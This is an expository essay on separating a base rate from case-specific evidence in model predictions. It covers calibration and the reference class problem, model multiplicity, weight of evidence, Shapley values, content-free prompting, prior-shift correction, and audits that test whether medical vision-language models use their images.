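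Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups can't make a score "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, as its defenders often say it does, because everyone belongs to many groups. This argument raises the reference class problem, which Hájek found in every major interpretation of probability.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, which stands for an 80% risk, to people in eight equally large groups defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, the outcome rate is 80% for white people, black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we class her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we class her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Calibration by race and age doesn't settle which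 of these figures is her risk.

Hu thinks that checking calibration within more groups helps only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every possible group, because for any other predictor we could define a group of the people it gets wrong. If we could identify the right class for each person, we could look up its rate and would not need the reassurance of calibration.

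Hu argues that algorithms score individuals and not the average woman, so a defender's claim that women's scores mean the same as men's on average would be little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading.

A stronger reply is that a score's meaning depends on what the decision-maker knows. If the scores are calibrated within every combination of facts in a judge's file, the judge has no reason, based on the file, to read the same score differently for two people. The group of people the algorithm gets wrong is no objection, because nobody can identify them in advance. On this view, Emily's case shows only that the designers should also have calibrated the algorithm by sex and by combinations of the three facts, which would have given her a score of 70%.

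This reply seems right, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Hu attacks. It claims that scores mean the same thing relative to a list of facts, and a new fact about Emily could still change her estimate. As Hu notes, a judge with little information has to settle on some class, but that doesn't make the class a good one. The condition also quickly becomes impossible to check as the list grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce over a million combinations, most of which will contain too few people to count.

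### When two equally accurate models disagree

Two models can have identical records and still give the same person very different probabilities. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have a scan and a blood test. One model uses only the scan, and the other uses only the blood test.

| Scan | Blood test | Patients | Share ill | Scan model | Blood model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 100 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
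| Positive | Negative | 150 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Negative | Positive | 150 | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Negative | Negative | 600 | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Each model gives 250 patients a 50% chance of being ill, and 125 of them are. It gives the other 750 a 10% chance, and 75 of them are. So both models are calibrated, with a resolution of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.13. But for a patient with a positive scan and a negative blood test, one model gives a 50% chance of being ill and the other gives 10%. Researchers call this model multiplicity or predictive multiplicity.

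Roth and colleagues argue that we never have to leave such a disagreement standing if it affects many people, because it is itself evidence that a model is wrong. If two models' average forecasts for a group are 40 points apart, the observed frequency must be at least 20 points away from one of them. Their procedure, called Reconcile, works as follows:

1. Choose how large a gap counts as a disagreement, say 10 points, and what share of people the models may disagree about, say 5%.
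2. Find everyone for whom the models disagree. Stop if this is less than the permitted share.
3. Divide these people into those for whom the first model's forecast is higher and those for whom the second's is.
4. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the observed frequency. Select the model and group with the worst error, which is the squared difference multiplied by the group's share of the population.
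5. Shift that model's forecasts for that group by the difference, and go back to step 2.

In the example, the models disagree about 300 patients. Among the 150 with only a positive scan, 30% are ill, so the scan model's 50% and the blood model's 10% are both off by 20 points. The procedure breaks ties arbitrarily, so it could begin by lowering the scan model's forecast to 30%. A later round then raises the blood model's forecast to 30% as well. Two more rounds do the same for the 150 patients with only a positive blood test. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by 0.15 × 0.2² = 0.006, so both scores fall from 0.13 to 0.118.

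The procedure must stop because every round lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and no Brier score can fall below zero. If the gap is ε and the permitted share is α, the number of rounds is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial scores. In this example the limit is 8,320 rounds, but the procedure takes only four.

The theorem guarantees that the two final models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people, and that each is at least as accurate as when it started. With a finite sample, these guarantees hold approximately and with high probability, provided the data weren't used to train either model. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each person. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the procedure needs about 1/α² times as much data as estimating how often the outcome occurs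 in one group that makes up a share α of the population, or 400 times as much when α is 5%.

The theorem does not guarantee that the models end up right. After the four corrections, both still give a 50% chance of illness to the 100 patients with two positive results, although 80% of them are ill. The procedure does not correct these forecasts because the models agree. Both models have become more accurate, but neither is calibrated any more. Roth and colleagues mention an alternative, called Merge, that makes a correction for every pair of forecasts. In the example, it would give 80%, 30%, 30% and 5%.

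Even unlimited data on outcomes might not settle what an individual's probability is. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The record of rain would look the same in both worlds.

The theorem also allows the models to keep disagreeing about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine that Kasey is one of them and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that because such people are rare, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is sensible, but it works only if the institution has a second model and notices the disagreement.

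Both sides must also accept the same data. A family practice and a specialist clinic would first have to agree on whose patients to count, which is the reference class problem again.

Finally, models that agree on a probability may have based it on different evidence. Both models in the example give 50% to a patient with two positive results, one because of the scan and the other because of the blood test. A doctor couldn't tell from the forecasts which model relied on which test.

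## Formulas that divide an output into a starting value and case contributions

Several formulas divide a single forecast into a starting value and contributions from the case. The starting value is easy to mistake for the base rate, and what it measures depends on the formula.

### Weight of evidence for several features

If we treat all the evidence as one item, we can find its contribution by subtracting the base rate from the model's output, with both in decibans. Patient A's 69% is +3.5 decibans and the 20% base rate is −6.0, so the evidence contributes +9.5 decibans. A doctor can do this without knowing how the model works, as long as the model's forecasts are calibrated in the population the base rate comes from.

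Dividing the 9.5 decibans among several features takes a longer version of Bayes' rule:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of feature 1 + weight of feature 2 given feature 1 + weight of feature 3 given features 1 and 2 + …

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, calculated among people who match the patient on the features already counted. Suppose that A's evidence consists of a positive scan and a positive blood test, and that 1,000 clinic patients over 60 had these results (the counts are invented):

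| Result | Ill (200 people) | Not ill (800 people) | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 160 | 160 | 4 | +6.0 |
| Positive blood test | 150 | 100 | 6 | +7.8 |
| Both positive | 144 | 64 | 9 | +9.5 |

A doctor who counts the scan first gives it 6.0 decibans, which leaves 3.5 for the blood test. A doctor who counts the blood test first gives it 7.8, which leaves 1.8 for the scan. Both arrive at 69%, but they would disagree about which test mattered more. The shares depend on the order because the tests are correlated. Among the ill, and also among the healthy, people who test positive on one are more likely to test positive on the other. Adding 6.0 and 7.8 would count the shared information twice and give 86%, an error called correlation neglect.

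Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the weights. They suggest choosing the order based on any known independence between features, and otherwise picking it at random or sorting the features by weight. These conventions are reasonable, but a doctor who sees "scan +6.0, blood test +3.5" could not tell that the blood test is stronger on its own.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids choosing an order by treating every feature as if it came last. A feature's weight is what it adds once the rest of the record is known. For Patient A, the scan adds 1.8 decibans and the blood test adds 3.5. These weights total only 5.3 decibans because neither includes the information the two tests share.

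Sudjianto and Burakov prove that such weights can add up to less or more than the true total. If a credit file records the same missed payment twice, each entry gets a weight of zero, because removing one entry loses no information. If default depends only on whether two yes-or-no answers differ, each answer gets the full weight, and the sum is twice the true total. Averaging the weights over all possible orders of the evidence gives the correct total. This method assigns 3.9 decibans to Patient A's scan and the rest to the blood test.

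*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applies such a split to a classifier's prediction that a breast tumour was malignant. The prior log-odds slightly favoured benign, as did the radius and area measurements, but concavity and compactness very strongly favoured malignant. The case-specific evidence therefore outweighed the base rate.

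The order made no difference there because the classifier assumes that all features are independent once the diagnosis is known. That assumption is doubtful for radius and area, since one nearly determines the other. The split describes the classifier's calculation correctly, but it may exaggerate how much the measurements reveal about the tumour.

Most modern models don't contain the likelihoods that these formulas need. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose estimating them by fitting a second model to the original model's predictions. Their estimates were accurate even from modest samples, but both models in that test made the same independence assumption, so the test didn't measure the error from a second model whose assumptions are wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov tried several estimators on simulated credit records for which they could calculate the true weights. The best one removed a feature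 and predicted the full model's probabilities from the remaining features. It worked only when the full model was accurate, and small weights were hard to distinguish from estimation error.

A hospital can check whether the weights a model reports are calibrated. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what calibration means for such weights. A report of +10 decibans, for example, should be ten times as common among people who have the disease as among people who don't. A log-likelihood ratio that fails this test does not measure the strength of the evidence.

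### Shapley values and the background population

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one patient's output and the average output over a background population. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start from the average output over the background population.
2. Reveal the patient's actual feature values one at a time, filling in the unrevealed ones with values from the background population.
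3. Record how much the average output changes at each step.
4. Repeat for every possible order and average each feature's changes.

The result always satisfies

output = average output over the background population + sum of the feature contributions

SHAP, a widely used family of explanation tools, is based on this equation. SHAP can divide either probabilities or log-odds. The next example uses percentage points to keep the arithmetic simple, although they have drawbacks as a measure of evidence.

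Suppose a model predicts the chance that a patient will die in hospital. It starts at 5%, adds 40 percentage points if the patient is on a ventilator, and adds 24 if the patient's blood lactate is high (a sign of poor oxygen supply). A patient with both gets 69%. The table explains this output against two backgrounds, again with invented figures.

| Background | Share on a ventilator | Share with high lactate | Average output | Ventilator | Lactate | Output |
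|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 25% | 13% | +38 | +18 | 69% |
| Intensive-care patients | 75% | 50% | 47% | +10 | +12 | 69% |

The model and the patient are the same in both rows. With all patients as the background, the starting value is 19% of the output and the ventilator is the leading factor. With intensive-care patients as the background, the starting value is 68% of the output and lactate is the leading factor. Ventilators are so common in intensive care that being on one no longer distinguishes the patient from the others.

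Sudjianto and Burakov found the same kind of reversal in simulated credit data. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the applicant's worse score. Compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. (The choice matters to lenders, who often have to give rejected applicants reasons.)

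*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) considers the extreme case of a background centred on the person whose output is being explained, which amounts to using the narrowest reference class. The contributions are then close to zero unless the model's response is strongly curved, so nearly the whole output would look like a base rate.

The choice of background therefore needs a reason, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing it to fit the intended comparison. A doctor deciding whom to admit to intensive care would presumably compare the patient with everyone in the hospital, while a doctor already working in intensive care would compare the patient with others on the unit. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, advises researchers to report the baseline alongside the attribution, because changing the baseline changes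 the question being answered.

Some tools use a single reference record instead of a population, such as one with every feature set to zero or to its average. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral record. A blood pressure of zero, for example, does not mean there is no evidence about blood pressure. Other tools save time by condensing the background into a few clusters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity the tool estimates, so the result may not approximate the original quantity.

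The starting value is also the model's average output rather than a counted frequency, so if only 8% of all patients die, the 13% in the table is wrong as a base rate.

Tools that work in log-odds add another complication, because converting the average log-odds to a probability does not generally give the average probability. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, half of a group has log-odds of 0 (a probability of 50%) and half has log-odds of 4, using natural logarithms (98%). The average log-odds is 2, which converts to 88%, but the average probability is 74%. A display that converts the starting value to a percentage could therefore overstate the average probability by 14 points, even if every forecast is right.

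### How to fill in the missing features

Shapley values also depend on how the unrevealed features are filled in. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the choice of feature distribution affects both the size and the character of the attributions.

The model from the last section that reads only the scan has an average output of 20%. Its output for a patient with a positive scan and a positive blood test is 50%, so there are 30 points to divide. If the tool fills in a missing scan result with one from a randomly chosen patient, the scan gets all 30 points and the blood test gets none. For the model that reads only the blood test, the shares are reversed. This version can therefore distinguish the two models, even though their forecasts for this patient are the same.

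If the tool instead fills in the missing scan result using patients with the same blood result, the scan gets 27 points and the blood test gets 3, even though the model doesn't use the blood test. The blood test gets points because patients who test positive are more likely to have a positive scan, so revealing the blood result raises the expected output.

Filling in values at random seems better for finding out what a model uses. But it can create impossible records, such as a credit file whose balance and limit don't match its stated utilization. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by treating such linked fields as one block. Filling in values from similar people avoids impossible records and is better for finding out what a feature reveals about the outcome.

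Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley values equal the weights of evidence averaged over all orders if three conditions hold: (1) the model's probabilities are correct, (2) the tool fills in missing features from people who match on the known ones, and (3) it averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. The starting value is then also the true base rate of the background population. The usual tools don't guarantee any of these conditions, and a version that fills in values at random will generally break the second when features are correlated.

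### Comparing a model with one that sees a blank

Pointwise V-information uses a second model that never sees the case, so no background population is needed. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines it for a chosen family of models, which is the V in the name. Researchers train one model from the family on the inputs and correct answers, and another on the same answers with blank inputs. The measure is then

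log₂(probability the full model gives the correct answer) − log₂(probability the blank model gives it)

The blank model can learn only how common each answer is, so its output should be close to the base rate in the training data. Suppose it gives every patient a 20% chance of being ill and the full model gives Patient A 69%. If A is ill, the input was worth log₂(0.69/0.20), or about 1.8 bits. If A is healthy, it was worth log₂(0.31/0.80), or about −1.4 bits, because the blank model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the full model did.

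The two figures differ by 3.2 bits, which is A's 9.5 decibans in another unit. Pointwise V-information is therefore closely related to weight of evidence, but its score depends on whether the evidence pointed towards the truth.

A doctor could use this measure only after knowing the diagnosis, so it is useful for auditing past cases. It compares two separately trained models, so it measures how much this kind of model can gain from the input. The model in the clinic may have relied on the input to a different degree.

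### Estimating a language model's learned prior

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it on blanks, but they can give it an empty case, which is called content-free prompting. In *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on few-shot prompting, researchers showed a model one negative and one positive film review with their labels and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". The model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Changing the choice, order or format of the examples changes this figure, so the learned prior depends on the prompt as well as the model.

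To correct for this lean, the researchers averaged the model's answers to three empty inputs and adjusted its outputs so that an empty input would get even odds. In log-odds, an answer of 61.8% to an empty input is +2.1 decibans. If the model gives a real review a 70% chance of being positive, that is +3.7, so the review contributes +1.6. Starting from even odds, that would make the review 59% likely to be positive. The even starting point is a choice, and a user who knows that most of the reviews are positive should add that base rate to the result.

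The weak point is the empty input, because a language model may treat it as meaningful. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model judges whether one text answers or follows from another. When both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment", presumably because they are identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that a single random English word worked better than "N/A" for one model, which suggests that "N/A" was itself biased towards some labels.

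Correcting a model with random English words did not remove its lean towards the label "hate" in a hate-speech task either. Only random words from the task's own texts gradually reduced the lean. The model may have learned to associate the dataset's vocabulary with hate speech. If so, it is debatable whether the lean belongs to the prior or to the evidence, as it was with Patient A's age.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares several reference points for the same kind of correction, including an empty input, random words from the task, a prompt without examples, and the average over a batch of real cases. Each gives a different starting value for the same model. The paper also defines a "prior share", which is the size of the model's lean toward one label on empty inputs, divided by the average separation between the two labels on real cases. The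 prior share describes a whole set of cases, so an overseer can't apply it to one patient.

Averaging a model's answers over real cases needs no empty input. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, call this average the model's implicit prior. They compared it with the true class frequencies for models that assign probabilities to options chosen by the user. To match the true frequencies, at most 3.3% of the probability would have had to move between classes on a task of sorting requests by purpose, compared with 17% to 38% on financial sentiment and 23% to 27% on hate speech.

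A model's learned prior can be close to the real base rate on one task and far from it on another. Iqbal and colleagues also caution that a correct average doesn't make the individual answers correct.

### Replacing one base rate with another

Once we have a starting value, we can swap it for a better one. Given the old and new base rates, the correction is

new log-odds = model's log-odds − log-odds of the old base rate + log-odds of the new base rate

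Suppose a model is trained on data in which 20% of infections resist an antibiotic, and it gives a patient a 30% chance of having a resistant infection. At a hospital where 40% of infections are resistant, the same evidence implies a 53% chance. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that with more than two classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

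If nobody knows the new base rate, the model's own outputs can help estimate it. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker developed a procedure that uses the training base rate as its first guess. It adjusts every output to that guess, takes the average of the adjusted outputs as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

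Both corrections assume that only the proportion of ill people differs between the two populations. Among people with the disease, each pattern of findings must be as common in the new population as in the old one, and the same must hold among people without it. This assumption fails at a specialist clinic that sees more advanced cases, where a scan picks up the disease more often. The corrections then adjust for the clinic's base rate but not for the scan's higher detection rate.

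*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on models that predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive. The researchers trained models on three medical centres, tested them on a fourth, and repeated this until each centre had been the test centre. Replacing the base rate improved calibration in 15 of 20 comparisons and reduced the average calibration error from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In the five comparisons where the resistance rates differed by at least 3 points, it improved calibration in four and reduced the average error from 6.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers' tool, which is for research use, lets a user enter the local resistance rate.

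These gains are modest, and a hospital might see smaller ones because it would have to rely on past records, whereas the researchers used the actual resistance rate among the test cases. They also simulated a hospital with 40% resistance, where the correction reduced the median error from 20 points to 6. But the simulation changed only the proportion of resistant cases, so the assumption was true by design. The comparisons between real centres are a better guide to how the correction would work in practice.

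A language model that had no training set for the task has no old base rate to subtract. Iqbal and colleagues used the implicit prior instead. They artificially changed the class frequencies, then applied the repeated-guess procedure to a commercial model called Jev. Calibration error fell by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled cases helped much more than this method did.

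### Checking importance methods against weight of evidence

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses weight of evidence to evaluate SHAP and LIME. LIME explains an output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on altered copies of the case. The paper's weights measure how strongly repeated runs of an explanation method support a claim about which features are relevant, not the evidence for an outcome such as a passenger's survival.

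The researchers tested the claim that sex and ticket class mattered most in data about *Titanic* passengers. Each feature is either relevant or not, which gives four combinations, so they assigned a prior of 1/4 to the claim that both are relevant. The posterior was the share of runs that picked exactly those two features. If 80% of runs picked them, the odds would rise from 1/3 to 4, a weight of 10.8 decibans. If every run picked them, the weight would be infinite.

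With LIME, every run matched the claim for 27 of the 50 passengers, and only some runs matched it for the other 23. With SHAP, every run matched it for 23 passengers and no run matched it for the other 27. SHAP wasn't necessarily wrong about those 27. Sex and class were the most important features overall, but age may have mattered more for a particular child. The researchers interpret the mismatches as a difference between local and global explanations.

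A second experiment used artificial data with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them. When there was little noise, the trained model relied on the mixtures, so LIME agreed much better with the model's own ranking than with the three informative features. A faithful explanation should match the model in this way, so agreement with the real world is a poor test of faithfulness.

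In a third experiment, the researchers had no outside standard and measured only consistency. They took the claim for each case from the method's own average scores over many runs. The table gives the number of cases, out of 50, in which every run picked the same features as the average.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 25 |
| Mobile phone prices | 0 | 41 |
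| Customer churn | 5 | 50 |

SHAP was far more consistent, but a method that selects the same wrong features every time would get a perfect consistency score. Conti and colleagues prove that the weight in this test grows without limit as the variation between runs shrinks, whether or not the features are right. None of the three experiments compared the methods' scores with the correct weights of evidence for an outcome, so they don't show how well SHAP or LIME separates a base rate from the evidence in a case.

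### When the split is exact

All of the formulas except LIME and the last-in weights can produce parts that add up to the output, but each formula requires different conditions for the parts to mean what a reader would expect.

| Formula | Starting value | Condition for reading the rest as case evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence, all features together | Base rate of a stated population | The output is calibrated in that population |
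| Weight of evidence, feature by feature | The same base rate | The likelihoods are correct, and the reader knows the order or that the weights are averages |
| Shapley values | Average output over a background | The reader knows the background and how the tool filled in missing features |
| Pointwise V-information | Output of a model trained on blanks | The correct answer is known, and the two models are comparable |
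| Content-free prompting | Output for an empty input | The empty input really is uninformative |

We can make the parts add up from any starting value by attributing the remainder to the case. Patient A's 69% is equally consistent with a prior of 20% or 40%, and we need information from outside the formula, such as a count of clinic patients, to choose between them.

The contributions can also add up exactly and still be the wrong size. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked language models for the probability of a biological hypothesis before they saw any evidence and again as they saw more experimental results. They took each change in log-odds as the weight of the new result. These weights must add up to the total change, because each change starts where the previous one ended. But the changes were generally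 larger than the results justified, and the order of the results affected the models' answers, so the weights were a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

A correct split of the evidence may not describe how the model reached its output. For the patient with two positive results, the total weight of evidence is 6.0 decibans in both the scan model and the blood model, although the models use different tests. Shapley values with random filling distinguish these two simple models, but only by averaging over many artificial patients. Replacing this patient's scan and checking whether the output changes is a more direct way to test whether a model used it.

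## Experiments that remove or swap the evidence in a case

A counterfactual test changes one part of the input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes. A hospital that wants to know whether its model used Patient A's scan can run the model again with the scan deleted or replaced by another patient's. Deleting the scan shows what the model answers without it, which is one way to estimate the learned prior. Substituting another scan shows whether the answer changes with the evidence.

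Medical image questions suit both tests because the image is a separate file, so researchers can remove or replace it without changing the question. "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?" names a condition (air around a collapsed lung) but says nothing about the patient, so all the case-specific evidence is in the image. Most systems that answer such questions are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text.

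### Accuracy without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six image and video benchmarks. The models answered the questions once with the images and once without, and the prompt did not mention that anything was missing. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and tended to keep the most on medical benchmarks.

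Those figures include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 62% of the questions correctly with the images and 44% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But the questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Removing the images cut the model's advantage over guessing from 42 points to 24, so it kept 57% of that advantage.

The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned which answers tend to be correct for which wordings and options. These are base rates of a kind, but their reference class is the questions in ReXVQA, so they would be of little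 use in a hospital.

This result shows that a high score on the benchmark doesn't prove that a model uses the images. A model that receives the images might still use them. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

A model can beat chance without the image even on questions chosen because they seem to need it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. The model had apparently been relying on which options tend to appear together.

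Asadi and colleagues instead deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks, but some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15% with the images, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the filter kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly without the image, and it often gave the same wrong answer with the image.

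### Image-free answers as a measure of the learned prior

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on questions whose images had been removed. On all three benchmarks they tried, its accuracy was lower when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't disclose this. The model had the same evidence in both conditions, so its answers depend on whether the prompt discloses that the image is missing.

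This matters to anyone who wants to subtract the learned prior from an output. Suppose that Patient A's model gives 69% with the scan, 40% when someone silently deletes it, and 20% when the prompt asks for a guess without it. The scan then contributed 5.3 decibans by the first method and 9.5 by the second. Silent deletion is probably the better choice, because it leaves the prompt as it would be in the clinic. The difference between the methods also means that benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

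Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model has two ways of operating, and that it exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were present. They did not test this by looking inside the model. The added instruction both disclosed that the image was missing and asked for a written reason, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the disclosure.

When experimenters delete an image without telling the model, it often describes one anyway, which the researchers call a mirage. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, such as a chest X-ray or a photo of a mole, 200 times each. It reported disease far more often than a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The model's learned prior for these conditions is far from their base rate among people who upload a picture.

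Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. In ordinary training, every question comes with the right image, so nothing in training determines how a model should answer without one. They also ask how well a model could do in training if it ignored images completely. Its best strategy would be to give each answer the probability with which that answer follows that question in the training data. This is a base rate whose reference class is a form of words. The cost of ignoring the images is then

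loss of the best image-blind model − loss of the best model = I(answer; image | question)

The loss is the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The right-hand side is the mutual information, which is how much the image adds, on average, to what is known about the answer once the question is known. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, this quantity is small, and training penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring images.

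Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model given no image averages its answers over the images it would expect to accompany the question. If those images matched real patients' images and the model read them correctly, the average would equal the true base rate. But people mostly collect images that show something noteworthy, so the expected images would show disease too often. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, though it fits Gemini's diagnoses.

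### Blank images and swapped images

A blank or missing image is an unnatural input, so the responses in these tests may reflect how the model handles strange inputs rather than how it uses ordinary ones. The results do depend on how researchers remove the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same 400 medical questions. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model and of a version trained further on medical images and questions.

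| Image condition | Original model | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Plain grey image | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| Real image cut up and shuffled | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| No image | 34.5% | 54.8% |

With the grey image, both models lose about 13 points, so they appear to rely on images equally. With no image, the original model loses 22 points and the further-trained one loses 4. The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

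A swap largely avoids the objection, because another patient's chest X-ray is the kind of image the model normally receives. Swapping works best when the question only names a finding. If the text also describes a 30-year-old woman and the new X-ray is of an elderly man, the swap creates a contradictory case, like the impossible records that some Shapley tools produce. A swap also shows only whether the image affects the answer, not the learned prior, which is what the model would have answered without an image.

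### An audit of chest X-ray systems

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used swaps to audit eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five of the systems were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. Of the questions, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

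For each question about a finding, the researchers swapped in two other patients' X-rays. One had the same label as the original, so if the original showed pneumothorax, the new one did too. The other had the opposite label. A system that reads X-rays perfectly would keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The researchers looked at the answers that were correct on the original X-ray and calculated

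swap specificity premium = share that change under the opposite-label swap − share that change under the same-label swap

Qwen3-VL-32B gave 1,150 correct answers. It changed 48.4% of them under the opposite-label swap and 25.7% under the same-label swap, so its premium is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. A perfect reader would score 100. A system that always gives the same answer would score zero. A system that changes its answers at random would also score zero on average, because subtracting the same-label rate cancels out random changes.

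| System | Input | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
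| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Text | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Text | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |

Gemma-4-26B declined some questions, so its premium covers only those it answered under both swaps. The researchers fixed the rule for the three categories before they ran the opposite-label swap. Each system fell into the same category on 1,380 questions from a second hospital's data.

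LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question even though it received the X-ray. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Accuracy would not have exposed either problem. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answers "yes". On the questions that require the image, Gemma-4-26B beat MedGemma-27B-text by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the right answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no".

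The audit also supports the objection to blank images. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the model never answered "yes". The correct answer was "yes" for about 60% of these questions, so the model's share of "yes" answers did not match the base rate in any of the three conditions.

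The label "uses image" describes a model's average behaviour on one kind of question. These four systems still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. They changed 67% to 92% of their answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of their answers about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the system ignored the new X-ray, because the system may have misread it.

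A changed answer also doesn't prove that the system detected the disease, because the two X-rays can differ in other ways, including the patient's other illnesses, implanted devices and the direction of the X-ray beam. Doctors mostly use portable machines, which take the picture from the front, for sicker patients. A model that raises its estimate because the picture was taken this way is using the image to choose a reference class, much as older hospital classifiers used scanner signals. When the researchers counted only swaps between X-rays taken from the same direction, the premiums of the four systems were lower, at 16 to 34 points, but still clearly positive.

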